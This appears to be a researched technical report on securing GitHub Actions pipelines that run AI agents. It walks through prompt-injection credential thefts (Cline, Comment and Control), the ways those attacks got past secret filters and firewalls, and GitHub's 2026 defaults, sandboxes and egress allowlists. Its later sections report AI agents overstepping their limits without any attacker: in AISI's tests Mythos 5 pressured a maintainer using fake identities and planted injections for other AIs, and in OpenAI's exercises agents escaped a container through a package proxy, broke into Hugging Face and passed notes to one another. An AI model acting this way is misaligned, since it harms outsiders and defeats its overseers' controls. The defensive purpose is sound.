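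Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent had a shell, could write files and could browse the web, although it only needed to read the issue and reply. When Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, executed the planted command in every attempt.

The job's token could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret directly exposed to the job was the key for Anthropic's model. But the job shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker running code in the job could plant files in the cache that the nightly workflow would run with access to its publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the main releases, because the registries tied them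 to the publisher or the package and did not distinguish nightly versions from main ones.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, then published it on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

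On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, and it remained the current version for about eight hours. The only functional change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no unauthorised release of its editor extensions.

The thief may have got the token by misdirecting the agent. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February and considers the issue agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the thief used it. Cline's account explains how an attacker could have used this route but does not identify an issue that started the attack. The incident is strong evidence that the route was open, but weaker evidence that somebody used it.

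Cline removed the agent, stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a login tied to each workflow run. It now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working. The company concluded that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Comment and Control

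In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan, working with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three widely used agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the term for a server that directs malware. In these attacks, GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials.

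| Agent | Entry point | Excess permission | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | No limit on tools, and access to all the job's environment variables | Model key and job token posted as a "security finding" | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | A readable model key in a job that could post publicly | Model key posted on a public issue | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
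| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue that a maintainer assigns to the agent | Credentials readable in neighbouring processes | Four credentials committed to a pull request | Closed the report, then reopened it, paid $500 and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Claude Code Security Review is an AI scanner that checks pull requests for security flaws, so it has to read text written by the people who submit them. Anthropic rated the vulnerability critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. Anthropic's fix blocked the command Guan had used to list the credentials. Guan points out that another ordinary command reveals the same information, and argues for listing the few commands an agent may use instead of trying to ban the dangerous ones.

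An outsider can use the attack on the scanner only where the owner has arranged for pull requests from forks to receive secrets.

Copilot had the strongest protection of the three. GitHub filtered credentials out of the shell's environment, scanned the agent's commits for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all of these. The filter did not cover other processes on the same machine, the scan did not recognise the credentials once the agent had encoded them, and the network rules had to allow connections to GitHub, where the attacker could collect the credentials. GitHub called the exposure between processes a known limitation of the design.

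### Stolen credentials, unauthorised changes and false passes

All three disclosures involved credential theft. A stolen credential is dangerous because the thief can use it elsewhere, sometimes long after the job has ended. The unauthorised Cline release appeared eight days after the company removed the agent.

An attacker can also cause unauthorised changes without stealing anything, by getting the agent or a later script to use permissions it already has. Of Wang and colleagues' 496 confirmed cases, 391 could lead to a change on GitHub, such as an edited issue or a new label. The job token's permissions limit what can change. A short expiry time does little to prevent these changes, because they happen while the token is still valid.

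With an AI scanner, an attacker might instead want bad code to pass. The scanner's verdict is a prompt-to-script path if a later step uses it to decide whether to allow the merge. Checking the output's format does not help, because "pass" is a valid answer, and removing the scanner's credentials does not help either.

None of the three disclosures demonstrated a false pass, and hackerbot-claw failed in its attempt to get one. The small number of public cases is only weak evidence that the attack is rare or difficult. A leaked key is easy to recognise once somebody finds it in a comment, whereas a scanner that an attacker has manipulated into ignoring a flaw produces the same report as one that missed it without interference. A team would usually need a second review of the code to discover the error, and might still not learn why the scanner made it.

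### Exceeding the task without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access even when nobody has planted instructions. Goel's agent used a shell for tasks that did not require one. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a much more serious outcome.

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in simulated hacking exercises, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

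In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to read, which is a form of prompt injection. It was trying to complete its exercise, and no attacker had told it to do any of this.

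The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and did not specifically tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task made it appear that the exercise had no permitted solution. That mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent also exceeded its task in some runs where it had the information it needed. Given these test conditions, the figure of 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often an ordinary pipeline agent would do the same.

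*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the exercise in simulation to examine whether the model had believed that its targets were real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An owner therefore cannot assume that an agent will hold back just because it can recognise the harm when asked.

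An AI scanner that has to prove a flaw is real is in a somewhat similar position, with a difficult goal, tools and perhaps an open network connection. The pressure to overstep comes from the task its owner set, so keeping outsiders' text away from the scanner would not address this risk. In the AISI test, the agents reached real people through the internet access that AISI had given them, without breaking out of the isolated environment that protected the institute's other systems.

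## Limiting who can start the agent and which credentials it receives

An outsider who cannot start an agent has far fewer chances to misdirect it. If the agent must respond to outsiders, its owner can still remove credentials from the job so that a misled agent has less to steal or misuse. In 2026 GitHub changed several defaults to ones that help with both precautions, but it made most of these changes in response to attacks on ordinary workflows, and they protect agents only partly.

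### GitHub's changes in June 2026

The first change was to actions/checkout, GitHub's standard action for fetching code. In a pull_request_target workflow, version 7 blocks outsiders' code by failing the step if it tries to fetch the fork's repository, or the latest or merged commit of a pull request from a fork. GitHub applied the same check to workflow_run, a trigger that starts one workflow after another finishes, if a pull request started the first one. Owners who need the old behaviour must set the allow-unsafe-pr-checkout option, which reviewers can easily spot.

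GitHub later added the check to older supported versions of the action. It had planned to do this on 16 July, but the newsletter Main Branch gives the date as 20 July. Workflows that refer to the action by a movable tag such as v4 received the check automatically, but teams that had pinned the action to a full hash, the best protection against moved tags, had to update their pins to get it.

The check covers only this action. A shell command can fetch the same code with git or GitHub's command-line tool, and an agent with shell access may run such a command even if the author didn't include one in the workflow.

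Also in June, GitHub began a public preview of rules on who and what can start a workflow. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes event rules, which list the permitted triggers, and actor rules, which list the users, repository roles, apps and bots that may start workflows. By default, everyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows, and an attacker with that access could also rewrite a workflow file before running it. GitHub checks the new rules before the run starts, so editing the workflow file does not get around them. Administrators can first try a rule in evaluate mode, which records the runs it would have blocked without stopping them.

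The third June change limited which workflows can write to the cache they share. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, a workflow now gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if people other than the repository's collaborators can trigger its event. Workflows that start on a push or a schedule can still write to that cache, and ordinary pull_request runs can write to a separate one.

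A job without credentials can still tamper with a release if it shares a cache with the release job. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. The attackers opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained shell commands, and a workflow ran them. They then planted files in the cache, which the project's release workflow used to build two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. Houwing also notes that Adnan Khan had shown earlier that year that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison the cache.

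The new rule would have blocked the attack route that Khan later found at Cline. Under the current default, the issue agent could still have run the attacker's command, but it could not have saved files for the release workflow to use. An owner can restore write access, and the risk, with a setting called cache-mode.

### The December block and its exceptions

GitHub's last trigger change of the year blocks pull_request_target by default in public repositories. GitHub first scheduled the block for 2 November, then moved it to 2 December. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) also announced two-hour trial blocks on 9 and 16 November, during which affected workflows would fail with an error message. Because that notice predates the permanent block, which GitHub had already postponed once, owners should check their policy insights page to confirm that the rule has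 left evaluate mode and is being enforced in their repositories.

The block does not apply to private or internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition. It also doesn't replace an event policy that an owner has already set. Owners who depend on the trigger can explicitly allow it, and can also limit the exception to particular workflow files.

Issue and comment triggers are a larger gap for agents, because many agents exist to answer issues and comments. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, warn that the comment trigger carries the same risk as pull_request_target. They cite an April 2026 attack on elementary-data, a Python package. One of its workflows pasted comment text into a shell script and held a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used a single comment to commit a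 malicious file and push a release tag, and the project's own pipeline published the result.

Several known attacks and demonstrations would have gone differently under the new defaults:

| Attack or demonstration | Trigger | Likely effect of the 2026 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | pull_request_target | Blocked, unless the owner had allowed the trigger |
| Trivy token theft, February 2026 | pull_request_target | Blocked, unless the owner had allowed the trigger |
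| Khan's route into Cline's releases | New issue | The agent still runs, but cannot write to the shared cache |
| Daelman's test of Google's issue triage | New issue | No effect |
| elementary-data, April 2026 | Comment on a pull request | No effect |

The two attacks that the default block would have stopped involved ordinary workflows. Both demonstrations against agents used issues.

### Letting only trusted people start the agent

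A team could forbid issue and comment triggers with an event rule, but that would disable an agent that answers issues. It could instead let only maintainers start the agent. A few popular agent actions include a check for this, and a team can add its own to the workflow. An actor rule, which restricts who can trigger the workflow, is more robust than either check because a careless edit to the workflow file does not remove it.

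An agent that only maintainers can start can still read text written by outsiders. In Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, an outsider hid instructions in an issue, and a maintainer then assigned the issue to the agent. Requiring a maintainer to start the agent adds protection only if the maintainer has seen everything the agent will read, including text that the web page hides.

Approval of workflow runs has a similar weakness. Owners can require a maintainer's approval for first-time contributors only or for all outsiders. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends requiring approval for all outsiders, because an attacker could otherwise submit a harmless typo fix first and then send malicious code that runs without approval.

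If a maintainer starts the agent with a comment, the workflow should also fetch the exact commit that the maintainer inspected, since the outsider can push a new one at any time.

### Permissions for each job

The permissions of an agent's job token determine much of what the agent can do to the repository. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, warns that an attacker who steals a token with write permission may be able to change the code and releases. Mohler (2024), in *Securing GitHub Actions Workflows*, explains that an owner can list permissions at the top of the workflow file, where they apply to every job, or under a single job. Listing them under each job is safer for a workflow with an agent, because the agent then doesn't receive permissions that only another job needs.

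Some permissions allow more than their names suggest. A job that comments on a pull request needs write permission for pull requests, which may also let it approve the change. In the early years of GitHub Actions, a workflow's approval could satisfy a rule that required approval before merging. According to Houwing, GitHub added a setting in 2022 that stops workflows from approving pull requests, but still allowed approval by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. A team with an AI reviewer should turn approval off, because a misled reviewer might otherwise be able to give the approval that the rules require from a person.

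A permissions list limits only the job token, so it would not have restricted the personal access token that the attacker stole from Trivy's pipeline. If an agent acts through a personal token or an app's token, the owner has to restrict that token where it was created.

### The token that checkout leaves on disk

The checkout action leaves the job token on disk so that later git commands can log in, which puts the token within the agent's reach. *Audit Rules*, the documentation of a tool that checks workflow files for security problems, warns that a later step may also publish the token by uploading the whole folder as a build result.

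Adding "persist-credentials: false" to the checkout step prevents this. Git commands that contact a private repository will then fail unless the workflow supplies a credential another way, but an agent that only reads and tests code rarely needs such commands.

This setting protects best against an agent that can read files but cannot run programs. The runner still holds the token in memory, where hostile code with administrator rights can find it. The token's permissions therefore matter even when no copy is on disk.

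### Binding secrets to a branch, environment or workflow

An owner can store a secret for a whole organisation, for one repository or for an environment, which is a named set of secrets and rules within a repository. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow file must name each secret it uses. This protects against accidental exposure, but anyone who can change and run the file can add another secret's name.

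Environments offer stricter control. A team might keep its publishing token in an environment called "release" and allow only the main branch to use it, so a workflow on another branch cannot get the token by naming it.

An environment's branch rule works differently for the two pull request triggers, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). For a pull_request run, GitHub checks the rule against a special reference to the merged change, such as refs/pull/42/merge, so the job can't use an environment limited to the main branch. For a pull_request_target run, GitHub checks the rule against the default branch, so an outsider's pull request can start a job that passes a "main branch only" rule. The rule alone therefore doesn't protect the environment's secrets from jobs started this way, but the environment can also require a person's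 approval.

A scanner's model key can also have its own environment, separate from the publishing token. GitHub used to record a deployment every time a workflow used an environment, which cluttered the deployment history of teams that only wanted to store secrets. Main Branch reports that a workflow can now turn this off with `deployment: false`.

Binding a secret to a particular workflow would be more precise still. In March 2026 GitHub announced plans for scoped secrets, which a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive. It also planned to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. GitHub aimed for a public preview of scoped secrets within three to six months, but its late July list of completed security changes did not include them (GitHub, 2026). For cloud access, a team can already restrict short-lived credentials to a particular workflow.

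### Short-lived cloud credentials, step by step

A stored cloud key can remain valid for months, and whoever steals it can use it from any computer unless the owner has restricted it further. OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity to another service, lets a job log in to a cloud provider without a stored key. The exchange works like this:

1. The workflow file gives one job permission to request an identity token. In the file, this permission is "id-token: write".
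2. The job requests the token, and GitHub fills it with claims, which are statements about the run. They include the repository, the branch, the workflow and the user who started it. GitHub signs the token so that nobody can alter the claims unnoticed.
3. The job sends the token to the cloud provider. The provider checks GitHub's signature, the token's expiry time and whether GitHub issued the token for this purpose.
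4. The provider compares the claims with a matching rule that the company wrote in advance. For example, the rule might require the repository "acme/shop" and the branch "main".
5. If the claims match, the provider returns a temporary credential with the access that the company attached to the rule. On Amazon's cloud, this credential lasts an hour by default.

The scheme's security depends heavily on the fourth step. GitHub signs tokens for every repository on its service, so a rule that checks only the signature would admit a workflow from an attacker's own repository. A rule that checks only the organisation would admit all of its repositories, including any neglected test project with an unsafe workflow.

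If the rule for cloud access names the repository but not the branch, someone with a programmer's stolen token could push a new branch containing a workflow that requests cloud access. The Trivy attackers similarly added workflows to victims' repositories to extract stored secrets. The UK's Office of the Public Guardian's *GitHub Actions security process* advises teams to limit cloud access by branch, so that pull request branches can reach only development accounts.

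Package registries use the same kind of exchange, which they call trusted publishing. LiteLLM and Telnyx, both Python packages that the attackers compromised, have adopted it since the Trivy attack, according to Fiedler and Larson.

A thief can't use a short-lived credential after it expires, but it can still be misused while the job is running. If a job is allowed to request cloud access, a misled agent running in it can make the request itself and delete data within seconds. An agent's job should therefore have permission to request an identity token only if its task requires cloud access.

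npm also offers staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026. A maintainer can allow the pipeline to submit new versions but not release them. A person then approves each version before release using a second login factor, so stealing the pipeline's credential is not enough to distribute malware.

### Permissions for the example scanner

The example scanner works in a private repository, where programmers open pull requests from branches of the same repository. It can use the ordinary pull_request trigger and still receive its model key. The outline below divides the work between a job that reads and runs the code under review and a job that can write to the pull request:

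```yaml
on: pull_request

permissions: {}

jobs:
  scan:
    environment:
      name: scanner
      deployment: false
    permissions:
      contents: read
    # Fetch the code with persist-credentials: false.
    # Run the agent and save its report as a file.

  report:
    needs: scan
    permissions:
      pull-requests: write
    # Check the file and post the comment.
    # Fail this job if the scanner's verdict is "fail".
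```

Each line has a purpose:

- **`on: pull_request`** starts the scanner on every proposed change without using the riskier trigger.
- **`permissions: {}`** removes all job-token permissions from any job that doesn't list its own. If somebody later adds a third job, it starts with none.
- **`environment`** and **`name: scanner`** give the first job the model key and no other environment's secrets. The environment's branch rule has to admit pull request references.
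- **`deployment: false`** keeps scans out of the deployment history.
- **`contents: read`** lets the first job fetch the private code. A thief who stole this token could read the rest of the repository until the token expired, but could not change it.
- **`needs: scan`** makes the second job wait for the report. The second job has a new machine and its own token, so code that ran during the scan cannot tamper with its programs or read its memory.
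- **`pull-requests: write`** lets the second job post a comment. The permission covers other pull requests too, so the job should contain a fixed script and no model. The script should take the pull request's number from GitHub and never from the scanner's report.

The outline includes no permission to report a pass or fail because GitHub already records whether each job succeeded, and the repository's rules can require a job to pass before a merge. The rules should name both jobs, because if the first crashes, GitHub skips the second and counts it as passed.

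Neither job can push code. The second job can include the scanner's proposed fix in its comment for a programmer to apply. A team that wants the fix as a separate pull request can add a third job, again without a model, that has permission to write to the repository's contents. The Office of the Public Guardian divides this task further by limiting an app to creating the branch and having a separate job open the pull request.

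The split protects the write token better than the verdict, because hostile code that runs in the first job can overwrite the report with a "pass". The team can reduce this risk by building the program in another job that has no secrets and giving the agent only the output. Code that runs in the first job can also access the model key, unless a proxy outside the agent's machine adds the key to each request.

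The permissions list limits what a misled agent can do during a run, but a programmer with write access can edit the list beforehand, because a pull_request run uses the workflow file from the proposed change. Secrets that most programmers should not reach therefore belong in an environment that pull requests cannot use.

### Broken automation, maintenance and outside contributors

These restrictions stop some legitimate work. Robert warned before the July checkout update that pipelines relying on the unsafe pattern would break. The December block also stops harmless workflows that only label outsiders' pull requests, until an owner allows them. Workflows that lose write access to the cache still run but can no longer save files to speed up later runs. The owner can restore the speedup by adding a second workflow that fills the cache after each push.

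Maintenance takes time even in organisations with security specialists. By November 2026, the Python Software Foundation had set an event policy for the repositories of PyPI, Python's package index, but its staff were still moving a few of the Python language's own repositories off unsafe triggers before they could turn the policy on there. Fiedler and Larson, who did this work, hold security posts that an outside fund supports. Smaller projects may have nobody in such a role. GitHub's paid Team and Enterprise plans let an administrator set one policy for a whole organisation, but owners on the free plan have to configure each repository separately.

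Many organisations have not done this work. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, reports in Security Labs' *case for GitHub Actions security* that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow vulnerable to script injection or a dangerous trigger. The share of individual workflows at risk may be much lower.

Open-source projects face a harder choice because pull requests from forks normally get no model key. The AI scanner therefore cannot review changes from the people a project knows least unless a maintainer starts it by hand, which adds work for maintainers and makes contributors wait.

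A project can keep some automation by using two workflows. GitHub Security Lab recommends handling an outsider's pull request in a first workflow that has no secrets or write permissions. A second workflow, started by workflow_run, has the credentials and treats everything from the first as untrusted. For an AI scanner, the first workflow could build and test the code and save the change as a file, and the second could give that file to the model. The outsider's code then never runs in the workflow that holds the model's API key, but the model still reads the outsider's text. The job that runs the model should therefore give it no shell access and have no permission to write to the repository.

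## Isolating the agent's process and network access

An AI scanner that confirms flaws by running code has to execute untrusted files. Removing credentials from the job reduces what hostile code can steal, but the machine still holds private source code and often a model key, and by default it can connect to almost any host on the internet. Isolating the process limits what the code can read and change, and filtering outgoing connections limits where it can send data.

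### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls whether a program may open a file or make a network connection, and all programs on a machine normally share one kernel.

An operating-system sandbox uses the kernel to put extra limits on a program and everything it starts. The program can still use the host's files and tools, except those the sandbox's policy blocks. An Apache Software Foundation project uses such a sandbox, built on bubblewrap or Seatbelt, for agents that read reports of undisclosed vulnerabilities. A prompt injection in a malicious report could make an unconfined agent leak cloud keys or the login token for the project's mail. The project's developers say the sandbox reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

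A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, and it usually includes its own copy of the tools it needs, but it uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines on the same physical server.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, the installed tools and every file the policy leaves visible | Everything the account running the agent can reach |
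| Container | The kernel and any folders the owner makes available inside it | The whole machine, including other containers and their credentials |
| Virtual machine | The physical server and the hypervisor | Other virtual machines on that server |

Many failures come from configuration. For example, an owner can undo a container's protection by giving it access to the Docker socket, which is used to start new containers. Code inside the container can then start another container that can read the host's entire disk.

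Agents can also escape a container through a kernel flaw. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, AI agents in its research environment adapted a published exploit for a known Linux flaw, broke out of a container and took administrator control of the host machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which would have put another barrier in their way, so virtual machines are the better choice for code that may be hostile.

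A GitHub-hosted runner is normally a virtual machine, which protects GitHub's other customers from the job. It doesn't protect the job token or the model key from the agent, because all three are inside the same machine. To separate them, the pipeline's owner needs to run the agent either in a container within the runner or on a second runner that holds no secrets.

Approval prompts cannot replace any of these boundaries. Anthropic describes one of Claude Code's approval checks as "a permission gate, not a sandbox". A harness can check a command before running it, but an approved command may start a script that does something else. Limits in the kernel apply to the script as well. Pipelines also usually run with nobody present to answer a prompt.

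### The container layout of GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows sets up such boundaries for the owner. It entered public preview on 11 June 2026, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*. The owner describes a task in a text file, and a compiler converts it into an ordinary workflow with fixed permissions and network rules. GitHub designed the system assuming that the agent will try to read, change and contact things it should not, so the agent runs in its own container and other containers hold the credentials.

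The agent still needs the compilers and other tools installed on the runner, so the system makes the runner's disk visible inside the container as a read-only folder called /host. It covers selected sensitive paths with empty folders to hide their contents. It then starts the agent in a "chroot jail", which makes /host look like the top of the disk.

GitHub's reference documentation, *Security Architecture*, gives a slightly different description, in which the container can access only some system folders but can read and write the runner's home and temporary folders. Programs often keep login details in the home folder, so an owner should check what earlier steps have left there.

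For supported agents, a container called the API proxy holds the model key. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the provider. Code that searches the agent's container finds no key to copy.

Tools such as GitHub issue search also need credentials. The system connects these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to models. Each tool server runs in its own container, and a gateway container starts the servers and holds their credentials. The agent can read an issue without seeing the GitHub token, and the owner can list the operations that each tool offers.

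The agent's container is on a private network with no direct internet connection. Everything it sends, including requests to the gateway, passes through a firewall that allows only listed destinations. The set-up process drops its permission to change network rules before it launches the agent, so the agent never has that permission. The agent proposes changes to the repository as staged writes, which a separate job checks and carries out.

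This isolation depends on components that the agent does not control. GitHub trusts the hardware, the kernel, the container software and three privileged containers: the firewall, the API proxy and the gateway. The gateway is the most sensitive of the three because it holds the tools' credentials and starts new containers through the Docker socket.

### What hostile code in the container could still reach

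Suppose an attacker gets a program running in the agent's container, either through prompt injection or inside a malicious library. If the layout works as intended, the program cannot read the model key or the GitHub token. It can still do a good deal:

- It can read the source code under review and any sensitive file that the owner forgot to hide.
- It can use the model at the owner's expense. GitHub warns that the API proxy is not a separate check on which program in the container is calling it.
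- It can call the agent's tools and read whatever their credentials allow, which may include other private issues.
- It can send data to any destination that the firewall permits.
- It can change files in the home folder. A later step in the same job might load its settings from there and run the attacker's commands outside the container.

The last possibility is a good reason to do any later work in a new job. The program could also attack the kernel or one of the privileged containers, and GitHub acknowledges that the other protections may not hold if such an attack succeeds. The threat model leaves out covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication.

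### Withholding secrets while providing build tools

GitHub describes a trade-off between keeping every secret from the agent and giving it enough access to the machine to do useful work. A coding agent needs compilers, interpreters, scripts and the repository, and many agents stop working in a bare container.

One solution would be to reinstall everything inside the container, but GitHub rejected this because existing set-up actions already do that work on the runner. Reinstalling would also require the firewall to allow more download sites, so restricting file access this way would weaken the network restrictions. Giving the agent access to the runner's own tools avoids the extra downloads but risks exposing the runner's secrets.

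GitHub's compromise of hiding selected paths works only if somebody knows where the secrets are, and a set-up step can write a password to an unexpected place. Before version 6, for example, the standard checkout action wrote the job token inside the working folder, which the agent must be able to read. Showing the agent only named tool folders is safer, but an unusual build will then fail until somebody adds the folder it needs.

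A scanner's set-up steps that need secrets are often better run in an earlier job that passes on only their results. The agent can then see most of its machine but has access to little that an attacker would want.

### How an egress allowlist works

Egress means outgoing network traffic, and an egress allowlist names the destinations that a job may contact. The documentation for the firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows, also titled *Security Architecture*, describes the process for a web connection:

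1. Rules in the kernel redirect the connection to a filtering proxy, even if the agent's program ignores its proxy settings.
2. The proxy reads the destination's name. On an encrypted connection, this name normally appears in readable form just before the encryption begins.
3. The proxy checks the name against a list of blocked domains and then against the allowlist. An owner can therefore permit a company's domain but block one internal site within it.
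4. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it. Otherwise the program receives an error.

The firewall blocks other kinds of traffic, such as remote logins over SSH. If the proxy crashes, connections fail instead of going around it.

DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, needs its own restrictions. The firewall allows DNS queries only to chosen servers, by default Google's, so an agent cannot query an attacker's server directly. But an ordinary DNS server passes each query on to the server responsible for the domain. Code could put stolen data into a name under the attacker's domain, and Google's server would deliver it to the attacker. To prevent this, the owner needs a DNS server that answers only for permitted names.

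### Allowed services can carry stolen data

The main weakness of an allowlist is that an attacker can use a legitimate service on it to store or publish data. In its advice on sandboxing agents, NVIDIA calls each allowed endpoint "a potential data exfiltration path" and recommends listing only the endpoints the task needs.

The code host is the hardest case because a pipeline has to contact it. The network filter for runners in Namespace's *Changelog #16* by default allows the destinations needed to reach GitHub. Guan's Comment and Control attack on Copilot also relied on GitHub being reachable. An agent with a suitable token could post secrets in an issue, and the firewall would detect only an encrypted connection to an approved site.

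Removing the agent's GitHub token only partly solves this problem, because an attacker can include a token for their own account in the malicious code and upload the stolen files there. A filter that checks only domains cannot distinguish the attacker's repository from the owner's, because both are on github.com.

An owner can easily create this risk by copying the sample workflow in the firewall's *Security Architecture*, which passes the job token into the agent's container and allows connections to three GitHub domains. The documentation warns that the firewall controls network destinations and leaves file access to other controls. The sample configuration would protect against a leak to an unknown server but would do little to prevent one through GitHub itself.

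The firewall can also decrypt traffic and filter by full web address. An owner could then permit only addresses under the company's own GitHub account, which would block uploads to an attacker's repository. However, decryption breaks programs that accept only a specific security certificate, and it gives the firewall access to everything the agent sends and receives. A simpler solution is to fetch the code before the agent starts, let the agent read issues through the gateway, and leave GitHub off the container's own allowlist.

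Package registries pose a similar problem because they accept uploads as well as downloads. Vuksan, whose company ReversingLabs sells software inspection, discusses this in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026). Anthropic's models compromised outside organisations in several security evaluations, and Anthropic was most worried by a case in which a model published malicious packages to PyPI. A pipeline that only installs libraries should not be able to publish them.

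### Firewalls inside and outside the runner

An owner can place a network filter on the runner or outside it. Harden-Runner, made by Sharma's company StepSecurity, works on the runner. GitHub plans to put its own firewall outside the runner's virtual machine.

| | Harden-Runner | GitHub's planned firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On the runner | Outside the runner's virtual machine |
| If an attacker gains administrator rights on the runner | The attacker may be able to disable it | GitHub intends the rules to stay in force |
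| What the owner can specify | Permitted destinations | Permitted domains, network addresses, types of web request and encryption requirements |
| Trial mode | Records connections and suggests an allowlist | Records connections and links each one to the command that made it |
| Status in early December 2026 | Available for Linux, macOS and Windows | No preview announced |

Harden-Runner's blocking mode worked only on Linux until July 2026. Kurmi (2026), in *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*, notes that macOS and Windows runners often hold the certificates with which companies sign their apps. Attackers value these certificates because they make malware look legitimate. Kurmi recommends recording a pipeline's normal connections first and then blocking everything else, which reduces the chance of breaking the build. The pipeline's owner should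 still inspect the suggested list of allowed connections, because a recording made after an attack has begun may include the attacker's server.

Administrator rights are the main problem for a filter on the runner. Every step on GitHub's hosted Linux and macOS machines can get them, so a hostile program may be able to remove the filter's rules before it sends anything. GitHub's agent firewall has the same limitation. A filter outside the machine can still stop an attacker with these rights from sending out the secrets they have read. GitHub therefore overstates the problem when it accepts the limitation in its documentation on the grounds that such an attacker has "already won", since they can read secrets and change code.

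GitHub announced its planned firewall in March 2026 and aimed for a public preview within six to nine months, between late September and late December. It does not appear to have announced the preview by early December.

Some owners can already use an outside filter. GitHub (2024) lets companies place its hosted runners in their own network on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where their existing outbound rules apply automatically. Companies that operate their own runners can put a firewall in front of them. Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* (2026) describes this setup and treats the runner's network access as part of the security boundary. NVIDIA has designed a monitor that runs on separate hardware, out of reach of a compromised machine.

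An outside filter has to allow GitHub for the whole machine, because the runner must contact GitHub to receive its job and return the results. A filter around the agent's container can be stricter, because the agent does not need those connections. Using both restricts the agent to a short list of destinations, and the outside filter still limits it if it breaks out of the container.

### The package proxy in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

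An isolated machine with no direct internet access may still be able to reach the internet through a service it depends on. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, in an incident separate from AISI's tests that month. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym and had turned off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The agents could install software only through an internal package proxy, a third-party product that fetched libraries from public registries and kept copies (OpenAI, 2026).

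The agents could contact the proxy, which had internet access. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy to gain internet access themselves. They then broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

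On 9 July, an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine beneath its container and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. It later got out only through the package proxy, which those controls allowed it to contact. The episode supports using a filter that keeps working after an agent takes over the machine, but also shows that an agent can get past it through a service the filter permits.

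The proxy also connected runs that should have been separate. Many runs shared a credential, and from May onwards agents used the proxy to leave notes and files for one another, which they could do without exploiting a security flaw. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but agents reached the internet through it again within two days. Deleting each container after its run did not delete what its agent had left elsewhere, and on 19 July agents in another run found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to regain administrator access to the proxy.

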